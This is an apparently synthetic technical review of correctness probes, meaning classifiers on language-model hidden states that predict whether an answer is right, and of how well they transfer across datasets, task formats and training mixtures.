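# How many datasets, and how varied, does it take to train a correctness probe that transfers?

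## What a correctness probe is and what counts as another dataset

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model's answer to a question is right. Researchers want probes because language models state wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Running a probe also takes little compute, since it needs only one pass through the model, whereas some other methods sample many answers to the same question and compare them. Probes tend to do well on new questions from the dataset they were trained on, but they often do badly on other datasets. The usual remedy is to train on several datasets together.

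### Hidden states and the fitting of a probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, write the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $j$ as $h_i^{(j)} \in \mathbb{R}^d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the vector. Most probes use the last token's hidden state, because attention lets that position draw on everything before it. Qwen 2.5 7B, a mid-sized open model often used in this literature, has 28 layers and 3,584 values in each hidden state.

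To train a probe, researchers ask the model a few thousand questions, grade each answer against a reference, store one hidden state per answer from a fixed layer and token position, and fit a classifier that predicts the grades from the stored states. Running the model takes nearly all the computing time. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used about 160 hours of GPU time to collect activations and answers from six models, but fitting a probe to 10,000 cached vectors took under three minutes on an ordinary processor. They chose the layer by testing probes on 10,000 questions, which they then set aside. Performance was poor in the early layers and levelled off around the middle layers.

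The grading step is easy to get wrong. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had a second language model compare each answer with the reference. Matching keywords takes less computation, but keyword overlap depends partly on how an answer is worded, so anything in the hidden state that tracks wording will predict the grade. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, on a task where models write out conclusions, replacing keyword matching with two language-model judges lowered the share of answers counted as strictly correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. Under the judges' labels, a classifier given only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, beat the hidden-state probe.

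Two classifiers account for most of the work. Write $y_i = +1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for an incorrect one. Given a weight vector $\theta$ and an offset $b$, each answer has a margin $m_i=y_i\,(b+\theta^\top h_i)$, which is positive when the probe puts the answer on the correct side. Logistic regression looks for the $\theta$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2+\operatorname*{average}_{i}\ \ln\bigl(1+\exp(-m_i)\bigr).$$

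The first term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The second term shrinks as the margins grow. Applying the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ to $\theta^\top h+b$ gives an estimated probability of correctness. The vector $\theta$ is the probe direction.

The difference-of-means probe involves no optimisation at all. It takes the average hidden state of the correct answers, $\mu_{+}$, and of the incorrect ones, $\mu_{-}$, and uses the arrow between them:

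$$w=\mu_{+}-\mu_{-},\qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \mu=\tfrac12(\mu_{+}+\mu_{-}).$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this mass-mean probing and give a reason to prefer it for a probe that must transfer to other datasets. Suppose the model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not orthogonal to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the interference, which helps on data with the same mix of features but moves the probe away from the truth direction. The difference of means still follows the truth direction, as long as the second feature varies independently of truth. If that feature is correlated with correctness in the training data, though, it shifts the difference of means too, and neither method can separate it from truth. Training on a second dataset that lacks the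 correlation is one way to address this.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Suppose a probe gives three correct answers scores of 2.1, 0.8 and −0.4, and two incorrect answers scores of 0.3 and −1.5. With a threshold of zero, it classifies three of the five correctly, an accuracy of 60%. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. That is true of five of the six pairs here (the exception is −0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

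Now suppose a new dataset lowers all five scores by 3. Every score falls below zero, so the probe classifies every answer as wrong and accuracy drops to 40%. The AUROC is still 0.83 because the order has not changed. A new threshold can fix this kind of shift, but it can't fix a fall in AUROC, which means the probe ranks correct answers above wrong ones less reliably.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. On GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems, the weakest of the six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested answered 10.7% correctly. A probe that labelled every answer incorrect would be 89.3% accurate for that model, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because ties count as half. Some of the studies report accuracy and others AUROC, and an accuracy of 70% is not equivalent to an AUROC of 0.70.

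### Four prediction targets that papers merge

"Correctness" can refer to at least four different labels. The table shows them for one question, which country the English town of Hungerford is in.

| Target | What the model has processed | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer | The question and the answer the model generated | Whether that answer is right |
| Supplied answer | The question and "France", written by someone else | Whether "France" is right |
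| Free-standing statement | "The city of Hungerford is in France." | Whether the sentence is true |
| Success in advance | The question alone | Whether the answer the model goes on to give is right |

Azizian and colleagues study the model's own answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead use supplied answers in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Their experiment, with over 40 datasets, is the largest of its kind in this report. For multiple-choice datasets, they use a random wrong option as the false answer, and for most of the others they use a plausible falsehood written by GPT-4-turbo. Marks and Tegmark study statements, and they explicitly exclude question-and-answer pairs from what they mean by truth. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

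*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 for 11 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Every answer was supplied to the model, and the paper leaves freely generated answers to future work. There is reason to expect lower scores on generated answers, because a supplied wrong answer may be one the model would never have given, and the model's hidden state may reflect little more than that. The model's own mistakes, by contrast, were likely enough under the model for it to generate them.

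CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, ran the comparison in both directions on a related problem, detecting claims that a source text does not support. For restaurant descriptions, a probe trained and tested on planted errors had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.99. On the model's own errors, it scored 0.71, the same as random guessing with a suitably biased coin. A probe trained on the model's own errors scored 0.90 on that test.

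The evidence is mixed on how well results for statements carry over to answers. Bao and colleagues trained on simple factual sentences and tested on supplied answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on Llama 3.1 8B's own answers to TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions. They report good generalisation, though in their companion tests on negated and compound sentences they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) report much less encouraging results in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*. Their probes for Llama 2 7B, at its best layer, reached about 83% accuracy on template sentences about topics absent from training. When they trained and tested the same kind of probe on sentences the model had written in answer to TriviaQA questions, accuracy was 59%. They had kept only questions that the model got right about half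 the time, which is a harder test than ordinary use, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the switch from template sentences to the model's answers.

Predicting success before the model answers differs more fundamentally, because a model that samples its answers may get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the correctness of one response from the model's expected accuracy on the question. If a model solves a question 60% of the time, the best possible forecast from the question alone is 0.6, while a probe that sees the finished answer could in principle get every case right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid the issue by switching sampling off. A probe can also predict correctness partway through a response. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used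 hidden states from the first 48 tokens, keeping only responses that had not yet stated an answer, and got an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features. Only 45 of those 412 responses were wrong, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Some papers mix targets in a single training set. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs a correct reference answer with a wrong answer sampled from the model, so a probe could score well by detecting which answer the model wrote. Even when all the answers are the model's own, the model usually endorses the right ones and rejects the wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness may track endorsement instead. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) examined answers the model had confidently misjudged. Conventional probes often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, and the signal that transferred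 between domains was the model's self-judgement.

So a result on supplied answers or statements is a reason to expect a usable signal in a model's own answers, but it doesn't measure how strong that signal is or how well it will transfer to other datasets.

### Dataset, domain and task format

A dataset is a collection released under one name. A domain is what the questions are about. The task format is what the model has to do with them, such as recall a short answer, choose among options, find the answer in a passage, or work through a calculation. Studies often use the same dataset, and so the same domain, with different task formats. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use TriviaQA to test recall, with no supporting text, while Azizian and colleagues use it for reading comprehension, with a passage attached. TriviaQA can also be divided by source, since its questions come from 14 quiz websites.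 Servedio and colleagues trained a probe on all but one of these websites and tested it on the one left out. A naive count would say the probe behind their 59% result had thirteen training sources, though all of them are parts of TriviaQA.

Five trivia datasets may add less variety than two datasets from different domains, because the same cue can work on all five. One such cue is whether the question is about somebody well known. Among the questions about birth years in *No Answer Needed*, the correct answers with the highest scores concerned people like Darwin and Einstein. Fame is a decent predictor of success on any trivia dataset, so adding more of them won't steer a probe away from it. But it is useless on a GSM8K word problem about how many hair clips Natalia sold in April and May. If the training data is half GSM8K and half trivia, the cue fails on half of it, which pushes the fit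 towards something the two datasets have in common, if there is anything. The results in Azizian and colleagues are consistent with this. Among their seven datasets, probes transferred better between the three that test general factual recall (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) than between those three and the biology and mathematics sets.

Subject labels are only a rough guide to variety, however. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.858 on simple sums like "What is 5 plus 2?" but 0.534 on GSM8K, although both datasets test arithmetic. Transfer also varies among factual tasks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that, with each of five prompt templates, statement probes transferred well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, including one built on lists of five cities.

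### Leaving one dataset out

In the standard test of transfer, called leave-one-dataset-out, researchers train a probe on $n-1$ of $n$ datasets, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until they have held out each dataset once. They must use the held-out dataset only for testing, so they also have to choose the layer and $\lambda$ without it. The test is harder when the held-out dataset is less like the training datasets. For example, holding out the only biology dataset is a much harder test than holding out SimpleQA while training on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. To measure transfer to a new domain, researchers should hold out every dataset from that domain at once.

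Papers use different names for these settings. Liu and colleagues group similar datasets into "tasks". Their "cross-task" setting excludes the test dataset's whole group from training, while their "cross-domain" setting excludes only the test dataset. Both are held-out tests in the sense used here, but they differ in difficulty. The "in-domain" setting adds training examples from the test dataset.

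A held-out score means little without something to compare it with. An AUROC of 0.65 falls just short if a probe trained on the target dataset reaches only 0.68, but it is a failure if that probe reaches 0.95. That probe's score is the in-domain ceiling. To measure it, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues split each dataset into five parts, train one probe on four parts of TriviaQA and another on four parts of the target, and test both on the remaining part of the target. If a dataset has several answers per question, all the answers to a given question must go on the same side of the train-test split, as Cho and colleagues arrange, or the measured ceiling will be too high. The ceiling is not a strict upper bound, because a probe trained on plenty of data from elsewhere could beat one trained on only a few hundred target examples.

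With these pieces the question of how many datasets it takes becomes a question about a curve. For a held-out dataset $d$ and a mixture $S$ of $k$ other datasets, let $\mathrm{AUROC}(S \to d)$ be the score on $d$ of a probe trained on $S$. Then

$$A(k)=\operatorname*{average}_{d,\;|S|=k,\;d\notin S}\ \mathrm{AUROC}(S\to d).$$

Testing single-dataset probes on other datasets gives $A(1)$, and the leave-one-dataset-out test gives $A(n-1)$. The points in between take more work because each is an average over many mixtures. With seven datasets, each held-out dataset has 15 possible pairs of training datasets and 20 possible triples, and a pair that spans two domains may well beat a triple from a single domain. Someone building a probe needs to know how steeply $A(k)$ rises from $A(1)$, at what $k$ it plateaus, and how far that plateau is below the in-domain ceiling.

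## Measuring how far a probe trained on one dataset transfers

To measure the first point on the curve, $A(1)$, researchers train one probe on each of $n$ datasets and test every probe on all $n$. The results form a grid, usually with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal cells are the in-domain ceilings, and the average of the other $n(n-1)$ cells is $A(1)$. The grid takes little extra computing because the same stored hidden states are used for training and testing. Ten datasets, for example, require ten fits and yield 90 transfer scores.

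### How to read the grid

Each row shows how well a probe trained on one dataset scores on the others, and each column shows how well probes trained on different datasets score on the same one. Comparisons are safer within a column, because every score comes from the same test answers. Along a row, the test answers change and some datasets are easier than others, so a probe can score higher on an unseen dataset than on the one it was trained on.

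A low transfer score should be compared with the score of a probe trained on the same kind of data as the test set. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a probe trained on true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.947 on new statements but 0.434 on real and fabricated citations, and its best score on citations at any layer was 0.528. A probe trained on citations scored 0.886 on citations for other questions, so the hidden states contained a usable signal that the probe trained on statements did not capture.

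Grids are rarely symmetric. Part of the reason is simple geometry. Suppose that the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers in a target dataset $t$ form two round clouds of equal spread. Let $C_t$ be the in-domain ceiling and $\theta$ the angle between the source's probe direction and the target's own. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(s\to t)=\Phi\bigl(\cos\theta\cdot\Phi^{-1}(C_t)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The angle is the same in both directions, but the ceiling belongs to the target. If $\cos\theta=0.5$ and the two datasets have ceilings of 0.95 and 0.70, transfer to the first gives 0.79 and transfer to the second gives 0.60. Real hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, which adds further asymmetry. A lopsided pair is therefore weak evidence that one dataset is the better source, unless the ceilings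 are similar.

Some cells fall well below 0.5, which means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which is about honesty more than correct answers, a probe trained on one kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements. Reversing its sign would give 0.72, but you need labels from the target dataset to know that the sign is wrong.

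The choice of layer can also inflate the transfer scores in a grid. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues picked each model's layer on TriviaQA. With Llama 3.3 70B, their TriviaQA probe then scored 0.499 on GSM8K. It scored 0.625 at the layer that worked best for GSM8K, but finding that layer takes GSM8K labels. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of probes for unanswerable questions, set a rule in advance that transfer had failed if the mean cross-dataset AUROC was 0.65 or less, or if the drop was at least 0.20. By that rule, transfer failed for four of six models in the main analysis, and for all six when the layer was chosen using only the training dataset.

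### Subtracting what the logits already give

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on all ten, for each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The datasets included trivia, questions about film roles, pronoun puzzles, maths and the sentiment of film reviews. The models answered in free text, and the last token could come long after the answer, so the probes read the hidden state at the end of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct, this raised the in-domain AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.71 to 0.85.

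Most cells in the grid were above 0.5, but lenient scoring weakens this evidence for a shared direction. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token position using the test dataset, and they reported either the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever was larger. A useless probe that scored 0.47 by chance would therefore be reported as 0.53.

Orgad and colleagues found a more serious problem when they compared the probes with a baseline that needs no training. A logit is the raw score a language model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The baseline takes the lowest logit among the tokens of the exact answer, so an answer with one doubtful token ranks low. When they subtracted the baseline's AUROC on each test dataset from every cell in that dataset's column, few cells stayed clearly above zero.

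Subtracting a logit baseline's score from the transferred probe's score matters because anyone who can read a model's hidden states can also read its logits, so a probe that only matches the baseline is no use on its own. It also matters because transfer alone doesn't show that the model encodes correctness the same way across datasets. The probe might have picked up how confident the model was in its output, which would help on many datasets even if the model represented correctness differently in each.

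How much a probe could possibly add varies by column, as the in-domain scores show:

| Model | Test dataset | Logit baseline | In-domain probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Winobias | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Math | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
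| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Winobias | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Math | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

On TriviaQA with Llama 3, even a probe trained on TriviaQA gains only 0.04 over the logits, so a transferred probe that gains nothing has lost only that much. Gaining nothing would be a serious failure on Winobias, where the model must decide which of two professions a pronoun refers to.

If the probe's AUROC minus the logits' is zero, the probe is no better than the logits, but the two may still carry different information. Two scores with an AUROC of 0.75 can be wrong about different answers, and combining them may beat either one. One could test this by fitting a classifier on both scores and checking whether it beats the logits alone.

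The exceptions fell into two groups. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film-role questions, which all require recalling facts, and among two sets of pronoun puzzles and a set on whether one sentence follows from another, which require common sense. Orgad and colleagues call the signal "skill-specific", meaning that a probe transfers when the new dataset requires the same kind of work from the model. Skill in this sense is closer to task format than to domain, since the pronoun puzzles share a skill but no particular subject. This account does not fit every result. Transfer between TriviaQA and maths was better in one direction than the other, and they could not explain why.

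They concluded that models have several separate mechanisms for encoding truthfulness. The grid is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because many different directions can separate the correct and incorrect answers in one dataset, and that dataset alone can't identify which of them also works elsewhere. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that a probe trained on all of its domains together did well on all of them, even where a probe trained on one domain had failed on another. This result shows that a shared direction existed, but not that a builder could find it without training on the domains being tested.

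Later work has supported the 2024 result on single-source probes. Azizian and colleagues found similarly widespread failures in their seven-dataset grid. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested newer models, including Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on seven datasets in three answer formats (short answer, yes-or-no and multiple choice). Average AUROC fell on new datasets, and fell further when the format was also new. Probes on raw hidden states, which were among the best in-domain, lost much of their lead. Probes given compact summaries, such as the ten highest next-token probabilities averaged over the answer, held up better. This fits the logit result, since the signal that transfers best can be read from the model's output. Srey and colleagues also found that probes with more capacity than a linear one generally transferred worse.

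### From trivia to other facts and to word problems

Because the probes in *No Answer Needed* read only the question, there are no answer logits to subtract. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained difference-of-means probes on TriviaQA for six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on five other datasets. These asked for people's birth years, the countries of cities, the winners of Olympic medals, the results of simple sums, and the answers to GSM8K word problems. The AUROCs were as follows:

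| Model | TriviaQA (in-domain) | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
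| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

For five of the six models, the probe did better on Cities than on TriviaQA itself. Medals was harder, and the probe scored above 0.7 only for the 70B model. On GSM8K, the 70B model had the lowest score of the six, so size did not help on every dataset.

Two baselines serve as the comparison for the probe, as the logits did for Orgad and colleagues. One is a classifier that sees only an embedding of the question text from a separate model, and the other is the confidence that the model states when asked. On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. On Cities, the probe beat the better of the two baselines by between 0.07 and 0.22, and on birth years by between 0.06 and 0.12. So the hidden states carried information about correctness that the wording of the question did not, and the probe's advantage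 appeared mainly under transfer. The advantage was less consistent on Medals, where the probe for Qwen 2.5 trailed the text classifier by 0.04, and on simple sums, where the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

The TriviaQA probes clearly failed to transfer to GSM8K, where they scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Training on more TriviaQA examples did not help, and using GSM8K to choose the layer raised the range only to between 0.55 and 0.68. Arithmetic alone does not explain the failure, because the probes transferred well to simple sums. One plausible explanation is that a TriviaQA probe mostly detects whether the model has the relevant fact. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, and those questions clustered at the low end of the probe direction. A word problem about hair clips requires no obscure fact, and whether the model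 solves it depends on steps it has yet to carry out. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

The hidden states do contain some signal about success on word problems. Probes trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, compared with 50% for the TriviaQA probes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85, averaged over three maths datasets, for linear probes trained on mathematics. That study used different models and searched over token positions as well as layers, so its figures are not upper limits for the table above, but they show that probes can predict success on maths problems before the model answers. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one, where the model reasoned for longer.

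The TriviaQA probe for Ministral 8B failed differently on Cities, with an AUROC of 0.840 but an accuracy of 50.0%. This is the threshold problem described earlier, and a few labelled questions from Cities could fix it without a new source dataset.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also tested the remaining pairs of training and test datasets. TriviaQA was the best training dataset across the six models, and they suggest that its variety leaves fewer dataset-specific cues to exploit. Probes trained on cities or birth years did well in-domain but transferred well to some datasets and badly to others. Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty with a probe trained only on TruthfulQA. In the six-model study, transfer succeeded on the most pairs with Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that a probe trained on one dataset may transfer more widely in a larger model, but no other model in the study was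 that size.

### Between mathematics and logic

The probe trained on TriviaQA failed on GSM8K, which leaves open whether one trained on another maths dataset would do better. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that write long chains of reasoning and often reach several intermediate answers. They split each chain into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had a second language model grade the answer in each chunk, and trained a probe on the chunk's last hidden state. Their probes are therefore applied after the model has reached an answer, which makes the task easier than predicting success from the question.

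They used three maths datasets of rising difficulty, GSM8K, MATH and AIME (a competition for strong school students), and a set of logic puzzles called KnowLogic. Besides AUROC they report expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups answers by the probability the probe assigns them and averages the gap between that probability and the share that are actually correct. Zero is perfect. The table gives AUROC first and calibration error second for R1-Distill-Llama-8B:

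| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

GSM8K and MATH are close to interchangeable here. The MATH probe scored slightly higher on GSM8K than the probe trained on GSM8K. In the four other models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, probes transferred between the two datasets with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.90. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports a similar result for probes used to decide when a model should abandon a problem. A probe trained on GSM8K nearly matched the in-domain probe on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. A probe trained on OlympiadBench fell slightly further behind the in-domain probe on GSM8K.

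QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, is an exception, since a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K in this model. The study included only one such model, so it cannot show whether the training method is responsible.

On AIME, calibration suffered most. A probe trained on AIME had a calibration error of 0.10, while probes trained on other datasets had errors between 0.25 and 0.31. Different success rates probably explain some of this gap. About 71% of the intermediate answers in the GSM8K training data were correct, and 77% in MATH, but only 35% in AIME. Success rates can't explain all of it, because KnowLogic's rate was closer to AIME's, at 44%, and its probe was the worst calibrated. Zhang and colleagues use the probe's probabilities to stop the model once an answer seems likely to be correct, so an overconfident probe would stop it on wrong answers. The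 AIME AUROCs deserve less attention, since the test set has 30 problems and KnowLogic's apparent lead could easily be chance.

Transfer between logic and mathematics was unstable. The probe trained on KnowLogic scored 0.77 on GSM8K in the table, but this score ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 across the other models. The reverse direction looks much worse, at 0.56, though KnowLogic's ceiling is only 0.67. The formula given earlier can roughly separate poor transfer from a low ceiling. For MATH and KnowLogic, the scores imply a cosine of 0.65 in one direction and 0.75 in the other, so most of the asymmetry in the scores comes from the different ceilings. For GSM8K and KnowLogic, the implied cosines are 0.81 and 0.34, a gap that different ceilings cannot explain. The GSM8K probe was the only one of the three with a hidden layer, and its poor transfer to KnowLogic would fit Srey and colleagues' finding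 about higher-capacity probes.

### What a builder can take from the grid

A useful test of transfer compares the best probe trained on a single other dataset with a probe trained on the target dataset, which sets the ceiling, and with a baseline that needs no source dataset. When the best single-source probe is close to the ceiling, training on a larger mixture can improve the result only slightly. On Cities, the TriviaQA probe for Llama 3.3 70B classified 79.7% of questions correctly, against 80.8% for a probe trained on Cities. Probes trained on MATH also come close to the ceiling on GSM8K for most of the reasoning models that Zhang and colleagues tested. If all the targets are like these, one well-chosen dataset may be enough, plus a few target labels to set the threshold.

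Training on a mixture of datasets could improve transfer between trivia and GSM8K, or between statements and citations, where a probe trained on a single source scores well below the ceiling. On KnowLogic, the MATH probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B comes within 0.04 of the ceiling, but the ceiling itself is low. More source datasets are unlikely to help much there, and it would be better to try a different layer, token position or type of probe.

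Picking the source with the highest score in the target's own column requires the target's labels, and the highest of nine noisy scores tends to overestimate how well that source transfers. For a target with no labels, the fairer choice is the source with the best average over the other columns, preferably those for datasets that require a similar skill. The grid also doesn't show how well combinations of sources transfer. Two sources that each fail on GSM8K might succeed together if their dataset-specific cues differ, but testing this requires training a probe on both.

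## Adding datasets and plotting accuracy on unseen tasks

The main evidence on larger mixtures comes from Liu and colleagues, who in 2024 published what appears to be the only curve for a correctness probe that runs from one kind of training task to more than a dozen. The curve covers Llama 2 7B. They also trained probes on the full mixture for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, but plotted no curve for either. All three models came out in 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the curve for a newer one, so scores on current models will probably differ.

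### Forty-one training datasets and eight test datasets

Liu and colleagues collected 49 datasets and sorted them into 17 groups of similar tasks, such as sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to. They trained on 14 groups (41 datasets), using up to 800 examples from each dataset, and tested on the other three (eight datasets). The test tasks were answering short-answer questions with no supporting text (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SciQ), summarizing news articles (XSum and CNN/Daily Mail), and choosing how a sentence or story continues (Story Cloze, HellaSwag and CoPA).

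Almost all the answers are supplied. For a quiz question about a 1953 novel called "A Kid for Two...", the right answer is "Farthings" and a typical wrong one is "Kookaburras". In sentiment analysis, the wrong answer is the opposite label. For the news summaries, the correct version is the dataset's reference summary, and GPT-4 wrote the false one.

Liu and colleagues' probes read attention heads instead of a whole layer's hidden state. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier tokens and outputs a short vector. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, each with an output of 128 values. Liu and colleagues first trained a small probe on each head, using all the training data together. For each training dataset, they kept the few heads that did best on its validation examples, then joined the outputs of all the chosen heads into one vector for the final probe. Probes on heads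 beat probes on whole-layer activations by at least 3 points when trained on 4, 8 and 12 datasets. They tuned these settings only on the training groups, which avoids the lenient selection in Orgad and colleagues' grid.

The test groups are closer to the training groups than one would expect from the numbers. One training group consists of questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with the short answers rewritten by GPT-4 as full sentences, and the test sets include both datasets with their short answers. HotpotQA, another training dataset, uses the same question-and-answer template as these two test sets. The total of 41 datasets also seems to include the six topics of one collection of true and false statements as six datasets, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of science questions, as two.

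### What each addition contributes

The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets for Llama 2 7B, where guessing scores 50%. "Asking the model" means prompting it to classify an answer as correct or incorrect. "Fine-tuning" means updating all the model's weights for this task, using the same training examples as the probe.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Asking the model | Fine-tuning |
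|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 | 63.3 | 56.5 |
| 41 datasets, none from the target's group | 69.2 | 70.5 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| The same plus the rest of the target's group | 71.4 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 76.1 |
| The same plus the target itself | 79.1 | 71.6 | 68.7 | 85.2 |

Asking the model involves no training. Its score changes between rows because the worked examples in the prompt change.

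The logistic regression probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 82.3% on new TruthfulQA questions, so its 54.4% on other datasets is a failure of transfer. Training on 41 datasets raised accuracy on the test sets by 15 points for logistic regression and 20 for the difference of means. However, three things changed at once: the mixture was more varied, it had up to 41 times as many examples, and the heads were chosen using 41 datasets instead of one. The number of examples probably matters least, since probes trained on only 10 examples per dataset did about as well.

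Some of the gain may also come from a better threshold, since Liu and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, and their rule for classifying an answer has no offset.

About 70% of the improvement only brings the difference-of-means probe up to the accuracy of asking the model. The rest puts it 5.7 points ahead, and it beats asking the model on all eight datasets. The margin over the better of two baselines (asking the model, or using the probability it assigns to the answer) varied a lot between models. It was 12.8 points for Mistral 7B, a base model that did badly when asked, but 1.2 points for Llama 2 13B.

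The third row of the table shows the effect of adding similar tasks while the target is still absent from training. Accuracy rose 2.1 points with logistic regression and fell 1.0 with the difference of means. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, logistic regression improved by less than a point, perhaps because the training data already included their questions in the long form. Adding CNN/Daily Mail lowered accuracy on XSum, the other summary dataset, from 75.8% to 67.7% with the difference of means and from 78.7% to 58.2% with the fine-tuned model. Adding a dataset from the same task group can therefore reduce accuracy, possibly because false summaries differ from true ones in different ways in each dataset.

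Adding the target dataset to the training data raised logistic regression's accuracy by another 7.7 points on average. More than half of that gain comes from the two summary datasets, where accuracy rose from 65.6% to 90.2% and from 85.3% to 95.9%. A probe trained on examples from the target can learn to distinguish GPT-4's summaries from the originals, which would raise its test accuracy without making it better at detecting correctness. On the other six datasets, the average gain was 4.4 points. The accuracy gap between unseen and seen targets is therefore probably smaller than the overall averages suggest, at least for this collection.

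### The curve from one task group to fourteen

Liu and colleagues added the 14 training groups step by step and tested on the same eight datasets each time. They report that average accuracy generally rose, but do not claim that every group helped. They give exact scores only for the full mixture and show the intermediate scores in a plot. Most of the rise may come early, but the experiment followed only one order of addition, so it is weak evidence for a plateau at any particular number of groups. Accuracy would probably jump when HotpotQA or the long-form trivia questions were added, whether they came fourth or tenth.

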